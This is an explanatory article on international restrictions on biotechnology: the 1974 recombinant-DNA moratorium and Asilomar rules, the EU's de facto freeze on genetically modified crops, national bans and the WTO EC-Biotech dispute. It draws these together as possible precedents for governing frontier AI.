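# International Restrictions on Biotechnology: What Happened, and the Lessons for Frontier AI

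## Biotechnology, its regulators and the kinds of restriction

International restrictions on biotechnology are laws, treaties and declarations that groups of states use to limit the genetic modification of living things and the sale or release of the resulting products. Most date from the 1990s or later and come from the European Union, the Council of Europe or a United Nations body. They cover genetically modified crops, gene-edited plants, sterile seeds, human cloning, the editing of human embryos, and gene drives, which are genetic elements that can spread through a wild population because more than the usual half of offspring inherit them. Some of these restrictions still stand roughly as written, while others have lapsed or changed a great deal. Advocates of international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now look to them for precedents.

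### The biology

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes carry the instructions for making proteins. Genetic modification in its older form means taking a gene from one organism and putting it into another, often an unrelated one. The technique behind it, recombinant DNA, dates from the early 1970s. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that the cut ends stick to other DNA cut the same way. A researcher joins two such pieces and puts the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the DNA whenever it divides. Plant scientists later used the same principle to give maize a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. EU law defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur by mating or natural recombination.

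Gene editing changes an organism's own DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding foreign DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, came into use around 2013. A guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching DNA sequence, and the sequence is changed when the cell repairs the cut. Edits to a patient's blood or liver cells are not inherited, but edits to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can pass to every later generation, so heritable genome editing has its own rules.

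Cloning an animal means making a genetic copy of it. The usual method is to replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied, then let the egg develop. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was made this way. Molecular biologists also speak of "cloning" a piece of DNA when they have bacteria copy it, which is routine laboratory work that the bans on human cloning do not cover.

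### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar rules

Scientists restricted recombinant DNA research before any international body did. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he held off putting the DNA into *E. coli*. In 1973 other researchers put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

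The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 his committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The first type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For the wider group of experiments that joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. It admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would hold back some worthwhile science.

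Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. So does *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two organisers of the 1975 conference that ended the moratorium. The committee had proposed no inspections, so the claim rests on the accounts of people in the field, especially Berg. Still, few laboratories could do the work, and a published result would have exposed a violator.

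In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They decided, not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Low-risk work added restricted access, and safety cabinets for steps that produce a spray. For moderate-risk work, laboratories had to keep their air pressure below that outside, so that air flowed in, and use bacteria less able to multiply outside the laboratory. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving,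 and treatment of all waste and exhaust air.

A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and copying DNA that contained toxin genes. Berg and colleagues called all these assignments interim, to be revised "upward or downward in the light of future experience".

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For example, the middle grade of weakened *E. coli* had to be weak enough that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Federal, state and local legislators proposed legal controls in those years, but according to the National Library of Medicine none became law. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded the vast majority of recombinant-DNA projects and could withdraw the money. The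 guidelines also included a procedure for amending them, which the NIH used. By 1995, Berg and Singer report, most recombinant-DNA experiments were unregulated, and millions had been done with no documented hazard to public health.

Asilomar's organisers deliberately kept ethics and law off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because applications to people, animals and crops seemed remote. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this self-governance by scientists won public acquiescence in the short run but bred distrust later. Asilomar is still hard to improve on as a baseline for the international cases, because it involved a narrow halt with a stated condition for ending it, followed by graded rules that loosened as evidence came in, and none of this needed a treaty.

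### Who can bind whom

States restricting a technology together have several legal instruments to choose from, and the differences between them decide much of what follows.

The European Union has the strongest powers, because its 27 member states have given it the power to make law. Article 288 of its treaty lists the kinds of legal act it can adopt (European Union, 2012). A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state to a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law collection, gives the example of the working time directive, which sets a weekly limit that each government then writes a law to apply. A government that dislikes a directive can therefore delay applying it, which is harder to do with a regulation. A decision binds those to whom the EU addresses it, and a recommendation is not binding.

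The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is separate from the EU and larger than it. It works through conventions, which are treaties. As the Council's *About Treaties* explains, conventions owe their legal existence to the consent of the member states that sign and ratify them, so a member state can remain outside a convention that the Council has adopted. Most conventions also allow non-members to join by invitation.

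Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty, including one made under the United Nations, creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. A state that has not joined a treaty is called a non-party. Treaties may be called "conventions", "covenants" or "protocols", and all are equally binding, according to the Department of Justice Canada. But a protocol is a separate treaty, so a state may join the parent convention without joining the protocol.

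Many treaties also set up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of member governments that takes decisions between the treaty's rare amendments. The legal force of those decisions is unsettled. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice described two ways they can have legal effect. The treaty itself may make a decision binding. Or a decision may express "agreement in substance" among the parties about what the treaty means, in which case courts and governments must take it into account when they interpret the text.

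The second route could give much old conference language more legal weight than the delegates intended. In Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao note that the Court used it only once, for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and gave no test for when a decision qualifies. They expect the reasoning to affect other treaties with such conferences, including the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose conference has dealt with sterile seeds and gene drives. They also see a problem with consent. Most of these conferences work by consensus, so a government that let a text through to avoid blocking everything else could be held to a reading it never fully endorsed.

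UN General Assembly declarations are weaker still, because they are recommendations. According to the UN's student guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, diplomats therefore work hard for consensus, because states that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out.

### Bans, moratoria and milder restrictions

A ban is meant to be permanent and a moratorium temporary. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) adopts this distinction from earlier work and adds that a moratorium can come from legislation, other government policy or scientists themselves. In practice, a moratorium with no end date and no condition for lifting it may last as long as a ban. Officials can also impose a moratorium without formally adopting one, by leaving applications undecided. The European freeze on genetically modified crops was a de facto moratorium of this kind.

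Pre-market approval, under which nobody may sell or release a product until an authority has assessed and authorised it, is milder on paper than a ban. It works as a safety check if the authority decides promptly, but if the authority never decides, the developer is as badly off as under a ban and has no refusal to appeal against. A labelling rule allows the product to be sold and leaves the choice to buyers, though a supermarket that expects customers to avoid the label may never stock it. A funding limit withholds public money from an activity but leaves it legal. The NIH guidelines show that this is enough when there is one dominant funder and few researchers have money from elsewhere.

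### The precautionary principle

Many of these restrictions are based on the precautionary principle. Its standard wording comes from Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Principle 15 states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

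This rule is modest. It applies only above a threshold of harm, and states apply it according to their capabilities and may consider cost. It removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. The climate treaties contain a close variant. In its opinion for the United Nations, the International Court of Justice treated precaution in those treaties as a guide to interpreting their other obligations, not as a separate duty.

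Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require the developer to show that a product is safe before using it. They can lead to a different decision from the Rio wording on the same facts. Suppose that nobody has found any harm from a new crop, but nobody has studied its effect on wild relatives for longer than three years. Under the Rio wording, a government may restrict the crop if it sees a serious threat and the measure is worth its cost. Under the strong version, nobody may plant the crop until the developer fills that gap, and the wait may continue indefinitely because further study can always reveal another gap. The strong version is also open to objection on precautionary grounds, because keeping out a crop that would have prevented hunger or disease also risks serious harm. The 1974 letter leaned towards the strong version, because work stopped until evidence or safeguards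 arrived, but the Asilomar conference moved away from it within a year.

### Process-based and product-based rules

Any restriction needs a criterion for when it applies. A process-based rule applies to a product because of how it was made, and a product-based rule applies because of the product's characteristics.

Oilseed rape that survives a weedkiller shows how process-based and product-based rules differ. A breeder can produce it by inserting a bacterial gene, or by treating plant cells with a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the ones that tolerate the spray. Under a process-based rule aimed at inserted genes, only the first plant needs special approval. Canada's product-based rule covers plants with new traits however the breeder obtained them, so both plants go to the regulator.

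Berg and Singer call the process-based approach scientifically indefensible. They argue that it treats plants with precise, known changes more strictly than conventionally bred plants, which probably carry unknown ones. The case for process-based rules is strongest when a technique is new, because nobody can yet say which features of its products are dangerous, and the technique may be the only thing a regulator can recognise in advance. Rules triggered by the technique alone become outdated unless somebody has the power and the will to revise them. The Asilomar scheme was only partly process-based. It covered experiments that used recombinant DNA, but set the level of containment according to the organisms and genes involved.

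### Frontier AI, and what to ask of each case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data instead of being written by hand. People compare AI with biotechnology because researchers in both fields warned about their own work before the worst harms they feared had happened, and some asked for a halt. In 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar itself to draw up principles. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Vermeer thinks governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain and may pose great risks, though he finds no earlier technology that is a perfect analogue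 for AI.

Whether the precedents help depends on their details, which the same five questions bring out in every case. Whom did the restriction bind? Which states or companies stayed outside it? What triggered it? How was it enforced, if at all? How could it end: on a set date, on new evidence, by a vote, or only with the agreement of everyone who had made it?

The fifth question, what would have happened without the restriction, is the hardest because the answer is never on record. In the case of Asilomar, the experiments turned out to be safe, so the containment rules may have prevented no accidents, and compared with unrestricted research they would look like a burden with no benefit. But legislators were drafting laws at the time, and Berg and Singer believe that the scientists' caution helped to avert restrictive national legislation. If they are right, the realistic alternative to the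 guidelines was a statute, which would have been much harder to relax.

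## The European Union's freeze on genetically modified crops

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for planting or import, although no law prohibited such approvals. Governments and officials caused the freeze by leaving the ordinary approval procedure unfinished for each application.

### The approval procedure of 1990

The Council of the European Communities, made up of ministers from the national governments, set the procedure in *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for the Council and takes many decisions on individual products. The directive was a process-based rule that covered every release of a GMO, whether in a field trial or in a product for sale. It exempted mutagenesis, the older practice of causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation. This exemption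 later became central to the dispute over gene-edited plants.

The directive aimed to protect health and the environment and to create a single market, so one country's consent was valid in every member state. Every government had a stake in every application because it could keep an approved product out only by invoking a safeguard clause for new risks.

Bt176, an early genetically modified maize, illustrates the approval process. It carries a bacterial gene that protects it against the corn borer, a caterpillar. Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company, applied in France to sell it. The French authority had 90 days to examine the company's file, including the environmental risk assessment, and either reject it or send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. This period was paused whenever the authority asked for more data. The Commission passed the file to the other governments, which had 60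 days to object and had to give reasons. A single unresolved objection moved the decision to the European level, where a committee of national officials voted on the Commission's draft by qualified majority, which gave larger states more weight. If the committee did not approve the draft, it went to the ministers in the Council. If they did not act within three months, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal.

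In June 1996 most environment ministers spoke against Bt176 maize. According to European Sources Online, the Commission could still license it unless all 15 governments voted to stop it. Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, first asked three scientific committees whether the maize posed a health risk. In January 1997 she signed the decision approving it, which instructed France to issue the consent (European Commission, 1997). The formal procedure therefore favoured approval, and the Commission had shown it would go ahead against the wishes of most ministers.

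### Soybeans, mad cow disease and the supermarkets

Devos, Reheul and colleagues (2006), in *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops*, date the EU's first consent for a genetically modified crop to 1994, for a tobacco that tolerates weedkiller. British shops began selling purée from a modified tomato in February 1996. That April, the EU approved imports of Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soybean, which mattered far more than the purée because soy goes into a large share of processed foods. Suppliers decided not to separate modified soybeans and maize from conventional ones, and the EU saw no safety reason to require a label, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained modified ingredients. Campaigners blockaded shipments that year.

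Two weeks before the soybean approval, the British government announced a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and a fatal brain disease in people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the Pew Charitable Trusts count it among the food scares that had weakened Europeans' confidence in food safety and made them wary of modified food.

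In 1997 and 1998 the EU made labels compulsory for food from the soybean and from Bt176 maize if a test could detect the new DNA or protein. Major supermarket chains soon excluded modified ingredients from their own brands, and the last can of the tomato paste was sold in June 1999. The retailers' withdrawal makes the effect of the freeze harder to determine, because few European shops would have stocked a new modified food even if approvals had continued.

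National regulators disagreed about which harms to count. Devos and colleagues explain that under the 1990 directive, damage to farmland wildlife from weedkillers sprayed on crops engineered to tolerate them was an agronomic matter and fell outside the assessment. Some governments assessed it anyway. Austria, Germany and Italy also saw modified crops as a threat to organic or traditional farming, a concern that toxicity studies could not resolve.

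### The declarations of June 1999

Scholars quoted in FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) found that only Denmark, Greece and Austria had acted consistently against GMOs throughout the 1990s. Opposition was much wider by June 1999, when environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the directive. Twelve of the 15 governments signed one of two declarations, both reproduced in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999).

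Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg asked the Commission for full draft rules on labelling and traceability. They would try to get all new approvals for planting or sale suspended until such rules became law. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden stated more vaguely that they intended not to authorise any GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, whereas anyone could check whether the first group's condition had been met. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement, and the British environment minister told Parliament that his government had not supported a suspension (Hansard, 1999).

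In Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999), Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, spoke of a "de facto moratorium" and admitted that ministers could not legally call it that.

The five governments could block approvals because of how votes were weighted. The EU treaty then gave France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom ten votes each and the other members fewer, down to two for Luxembourg, for a total of 87. A qualified majority required 62 votes, so any group with 26 could prevent one, and the five had 30.

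Those votes let them block approvals in the committee and the Council, but the Commission still had a duty to adopt its proposal once the Council had failed to act. The freeze therefore also depended on the Commission's inaction. A World Trade Organization panel later reached much the same view. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel found that a group of five member states "and/or the European Commission" had prevented approvals through their actions or omissions. In March 2003 the Commission told ministers not to expect new authorisations before the autumn, although 19 applications were waiting (Times Higher Education, 2003). It was probably cautious because several governments had responded to the approval of Bt176 with national bans.

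Some companies waited years for a decision. A European Union document (2004) from the trade dispute lists among the pending files an insect-resistant Monsanto cotton and a weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape, both with reference numbers from 1996. No authority had refused either crop.

During the freeze, a separate 1997 food law still allowed companies to market refined products, such as oil from modified rapeseed, by notifying regulators that they were "substantially equivalent" to the ordinary product. Devos and colleagues list several that entered the market this way between 1999 and 2002.

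### The rules that replaced the freeze

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002. Companies now had to assess delayed, indirect and cumulative effects as well as immediate ones, which brought effects on wildlife into the assessment. They also had to monitor a crop after its release. A first consent lasts at most ten years. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Regulation of GMOs in the European Union* (2006) adds that the Council could now reject a Commission proposal by qualified majority rather than only by unanimity, a change that proved important.

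The new directive did not end the freeze, because the labelling and traceability rules were still missing. Two regulations supplied them in 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed, and lets a company apply once for all uses of a crop, including cultivation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a scientific agency the EU set up in 2002, assesses the risks and normally has six months to give its opinion. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, and must justify any departure from EFSA's opinion. The draft goes through the same sequence of committee, Council and Commission as before. The regulation also rules out approving a crop for feed alone if people are likely to eat it too. In the United States, StarLink, a maize approved only for animals, had turned up in human food.

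Regulation 1830/2003 requires written records each time a GMO is sold along the supply chain. A company that sells modified seed must tell the buyer in writing that the seed is modified and give the code that identifies the modification. A farmer who grows the seed must do the same for whoever buys the harvest. Buyers and sellers must keep these records for five years. The old labelling rule applied only if a test could find modified DNA or protein, but the new one covers any food made from a GMO, even highly refined maize oil with no detectable trace of either. For such products, the records are the only practical way to check the label.

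Since pollen drifts and grain silos are never perfectly clean, the law allows traces of GMOs. A conventional product needs no label if no more than 0.9% of it comes from approved GMOs and the producer can show that their presence was accidental or technically unavoidable. For three years the law also allowed products to contain up to 0.5% genetically modified material that EU scientists had judged safe but the EU had not yet approved. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed carry no label.

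### Bt11 and the return of approvals

These rules met the condition that the five governments had set in 1999. The vote on Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta, tested whether those governments would now let approvals through. The industry association EuropaBio dated the application to 1998 in a statement carried in Bionity's *Council fails to reach majority in favour of biotech sweet corn*. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food had found the maize as safe as conventional sweet corn. National officials voted on it in committee in December 2003, and ministers in the Council in April 2004. The table lists each country's position, taken from CORDIS's *Member states fail to agree on new GM authorisation* and Times Higher Education (2004), and its voting weight under the treaty.

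| | Committee, December 2003 | Council, April 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| For | Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, UK: 33 votes | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, UK: 35 votes |
| Against | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal: 29 votes | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal: 29 votes |
| Abstaining | Belgium, Germany, Italy: 25 votes | Belgium, Germany, Spain: 23 votes |

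Approval needed 62 votes. In December the supporters had 33 and the three abstaining governments had 25, so approval would have failed even if all three had voted in favour. The six opposing governments held a third of the votes, which was enough to block approval. The Council could not reject the maize either, because rejection also needed 62 votes.

Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg voted no in April 2004, even though the labelling and traceability rules they had asked for were in force by then. Italy was the only one of the five signatories to change sides. The governments were not obliged to vote yes once the rules were in place, and their voters did not support the crops any more than before.

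This time the Commission used its power. Facing a trade complaint from the United States, it approved Bt11 as food on 19 May 2004. By early 2006 nine products had been approved, according to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* (2006). But in the list that Devos and colleagues drew up in January 2007, the newest entry for a crop that farmers could plant was still from April 1998.

### National bans on approved crops

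A government that failed to block a product's approval could still ban the product at home. The safeguard clause of the 1990 directive, which the 2001 directive kept, let a member state with "justifiable reasons" to see a risk provisionally prohibit the use or sale of an approved product. The EU was then supposed to decide within three months whether the ban could stand.

Governments invoked the clause nine times up to 2000. Austria did so three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom once each. The EU's scientific committees reviewed every case and found no new evidence that would justify overturning the approval. Yet the Commission was slow to act against the bans. In December 1999, Reuters reported that the Commission was unlikely to sue soon, at a time of growing public suspicion of modified food (Mann, 1999).

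Britain withdrew its ban, and the other five countries renotified theirs under the new directive. EFSA reviewed their additional information in July 2004 and again found nothing that changed the original assessments. In November 2004 the committee of national officials deadlocked on the Commission's proposals to lift the eight bans, so the proposals went to the Council. On 24 June 2005 ministers rejected all eight proposals. This was the first time the Council had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on GMOs, according to the Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005).

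Under the 1990 rules, the Commission could have lifted the bans unless every government objected. Under the new rules, a qualified majority could stop it, and a qualified majority opposed lifting these bans. The Commission still got its way when the Council reached no decision. After Greece banned 17 seed varieties of MON810, another insect-resistant maize, ministers neither backed nor opposed the Commission's proposal, and in January 2006 the Commission ordered Greece to lift the ban. A government therefore needed many more allies to keep a national ban than to delay a new approval.

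The scientific evidence mostly counts against the governments that imposed bans. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015) stated that no government had ever produced new evidence for a safeguard ban. Devos and colleagues partly defend the governments. They argue that any risk assessment rests on value judgments about which changes count as harm and what to compare a crop with, and that EFSA tended to present its opinions as consensual and to play down disagreement among experts. This may explain why the dispute never ended, but it is not the evidence that the safeguard clause required.

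### The opt-out of 2015

Directive 2015/412 removed the need for governments to find such evidence. While an application to grow a crop is pending, a government can ask to have its territory left out of the approval. After approval, it can still restrict or ban cultivation on grounds such as agricultural policy, land use, town planning, socio-economic effects or public policy. The opt-out covers only planting, so a country that uses it must still allow imports.

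*Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, lists the Belgian region of Flanders and nine countries that did not opt out: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. Part of Belgium and 17 of today's 27 members, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, did opt out.

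The opt-out did not end the deadlock, which suggests that governments had not blocked approvals only to keep the crops off their own fields. In January 2017 they voted on renewing MON810's approval for cultivation. Friends of the Earth Europe, which campaigns against modified crops, counted ten governments in favour, 12 against and six abstaining. Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands had opted out and voted yes, as one would expect of governments that cared only about their own territory. But 11 of the 12 that voted no had also opted out, so they were voting to deny other countries' farmers a crop that their own farmers already could not plant. Proposals to let farmers grow two other types of maize, one of them Bt11, had less support, with eight governments in favour and 13 against.

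### What Europe grows and imports now

MON810, approved in 1998, is still the only modified crop that farmers may grow in the EU. The EU approved a starch potato in 2010, but its General Court annulled the approval in 2013 on procedural grounds. Spain grew almost 70,000 hectares of MON810 in 2025, about 95% of the EU total, according to Guerrero. Most of it was in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is endemic. Portugal grew the rest. Modified crops covered 216 million hectares worldwide that year, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026), so the EU's share was about 0.03%.

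The area planted in Europe has also shrunk. In 2013 farmers in five EU countries planted almost 150,000 hectares. Three of those countries, the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia, have since stopped, but none of them used the opt-out, so it does not explain the fall. Guerrero points to competition from crops that need less water, and calls MON810 obsolete. No newer modified crop has been approved for planting, so farmers without a corn borer problem have no reason to buy modified seed.

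The EU imports far more genetically modified crops than it grows. In 2013 it bought 18.5 million tonnes of soybean meal and 13.5 million tonnes of soybeans, mainly to feed livestock, and grew only 1.4 million tonnes of soybeans itself. About 90% of the imports came from four countries where some 90% of the soybean area was genetically modified. The trade has stayed large, and in 2025 the EU imported a record 11.7 million tonnes of soybean meal from Brazil alone, S&P Global (2026) reports. Shoppers see little of this because genetically modified feed must be labelled but products from animals that ate it need not be, and most food manufacturers avoid ingredients that would require a label.

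Governments still deadlock on import approvals. A qualified majority now means 55% of governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and an appeal committee of national representatives has replaced the Council in the procedure. *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import* (Castaldi, 2025) describes a typical round. EFSA had given favourable opinions on two types of maize, a soybean and an oilseed rape. National officials discussed the crops in September 2025 and the appeal committee met in October, but neither body reached a qualified majority for or against. The Commission was then legally required to proceed, and on 16 December it authorised all four for ten years, though not for cultivation. It was the fourth such batch that year.

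## The World Trade Organization case against the European freeze

In May 2003, a year before the EU approved Bt11 maize, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where most countries agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. The EU lost in 2006, mainly because it had taken too long to process applications for approval. The WTO panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe or whether governments may ban them.

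### The SPS Agreement

The three countries relied mainly on the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, which came into force with the WTO itself in 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. The agreement covers measures that governments take for particular purposes, such as keeping out pests and diseases or protecting people from contaminants and toxins in food. A country may aim for more protection than international standards give, but it has to meet certain requirements of evidence and procedure. These provisions decided the biotech case:

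- Article 2.2 allows an SPS measure only to the extent necessary to protect life or health. The measure must rest on scientific principles, and a government may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows.
- Article 5.1 requires governments to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally when the relevant evidence is insufficient. It must use the information available, seek what it needs for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time.
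- Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) together require governments to start and finish their approval procedures "without undue delay".

Article 5.7 is the agreement's version of precaution. It adds duties that are not in the Rio Declaration's wording, so a government that relies on the article cannot simply wait for the developer to prove that a product is safe.

A panel of three experts hears each dispute, and in 2003 either side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser then has a reasonable period to comply. The WTO cannot change a member's law, but if the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

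### The beef-hormones precedent

The EU had already lost a case under the SPS Agreement. It had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban at the WTO. In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment.

The EU had defended the ban with the precautionary principle. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was a general rule of international law, but found it reflected in the SPS Agreement, both in Article 5.7 and in each member's right to choose a high level of protection. It added that panels weighing scientific evidence should remember that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when the harm could be irreversible. However, it held that the principle could not excuse a measure that broke the agreement's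 specific rules.

The EU kept the ban anyway. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of EU exports a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100% duties on a list of European foods that included Roquefort cheese. The $116.8 million was less than a tenth of one percent of US imports from the EU at the time, but the duties were a serious matter for the cheesemakers.

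In 2003 the EU revised the ban on the basis of new studies, and a second round of litigation ended in 2008 without a clear winner. The United States and the EU settled in 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, initially 20,000 tonnes a year, and the United States phased out its extra duties. The EU still bans hormone-treated beef, but keeping the ban led to tariffs on its exporters and later to easier access for untreated beef.

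### What the complainants alleged and how the EU answered

In 2003 the three countries challenged the general freeze, delays to 27 individual products, and nine national bans on products the EU had already approved. They did not challenge the EU's approval law or its right to assess crops before sale. They argued that the freeze and the delays were SPS measures with no risk assessment to support them, and therefore breached Articles 2.2 and 5.1 as well as the rule against undue delay. Canada and Argentina also argued that modified crops were "like" ordinary ones, and that the EU was therefore breaking the law by treating them worse.

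The United States was worried about the freeze's influence on other countries as well as its own sales to Europe. It blamed the freeze for helping to persuade some developing countries to restrict modified crops and to impede research on them, according to Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body.

The EU denied that any freeze existed, although Germany's environment minister had openly spoken of one in 1999. It argued that a mere practice, with no formal or informal instrument behind it, was not a measure that the WTO could review. It described the alleged freeze as a series of separate delays, each with a legitimate reason. For example, some governments had asked companies for more data, and others were waiting for the new legislation. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, notes that many applicants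 had voluntarily agreed to meet some of the requirements of the 2001 directive before it came into force. In some other cases, a product had passed every stage but the national authority withheld its final consent, which is harder to explain by a need for more information.

The EU defended the national bans as provisional measures under Article 5.7, although the European Commission had itself found no scientific basis for them and had tried to lift them. *European Communities*, a 2009 review of the case by the lawyer Howse and the economist Horn, points out that to win, the EU's trade lawyers had to persuade the panel that their own colleagues' scientific judgments were inadequate.

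### The freeze and the delayed applications

The panel published its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), in September 2006. The panel found that the EU had applied a general freeze from June 1999, the month of the ministers' declarations, until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

The panel also found that the freeze was not an SPS measure. According to InforMEA, the panel treated it as a procedural choice to delay final decisions on applications, which did not itself serve the EU's chosen level of protection. The approval law served that purpose, because it kept every unapproved crop off the market with or without a freeze. The panel therefore classed the approval procedures as SPS measures and the freeze as a way of operating them.

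Most of the complainants' case failed as a result. Articles 2.2 and 5.1 apply only to SPS measures, so the EU did not have to justify the freeze scientifically. The panel also rejected claims that the freeze discriminated between countries, restricted trade more than necessary, or broke a duty to publish new measures. The remaining claim was that the freeze broke the rule against undue delay.

No earlier panel had interpreted "undue delay". This panel took it to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. Authorities could take the time they reasonably needed to check that a product met their requirements. The panel then considered two possible justifications for the freeze.

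The EU argued that its existing law was inadequate and that better rules were on the way. The panel answered that labelling and traceability rules the EU had not yet adopted were not EU requirements, so waiting for them could not count as checking that products complied. It added that the EU could have attached such conditions to individual approvals if it thought them essential. This answer addressed the central issue in the 1999 dispute, because five governments had made their consent depend on those rules.

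The other justification was that the science was still developing, so caution was needed. The panel accepted that authorities could be cautious, but only within limits, since otherwise any government could avoid the duty to decide by pointing to unfinished research. An authority could still decide when the evidence was incomplete, by refusing an application or approving it with conditions.

The panel looked separately at the 27 individual applications and found undue delay in 24. The length of a delay was not decisive by itself. Oliva and Zarrilli mention an application for a modified potato that had been pending for more than seven years, but the panel found that the complainants had not proved the delay undue. In the 24 cases where the panel did find undue delay, the EU had to finish the procedure but could still reject the applications.

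Critics objected to how the panel had classified the freeze. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, written for the American Society of International Law, the trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho argued that the freeze was just an application of the approval law, which the panel did regard as an SPS measure. He wrote that by separating the two, the panel avoided the "burdensome task" of deciding whether the freeze had a scientific basis. A comment on a trade-law blog, *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), called the ruling "politically savvy but legally ambivalent". It cited an earlier case about cigarettes in Thailand and argued that a moratorium is a total ban on imports even if no one has formally adopted it.

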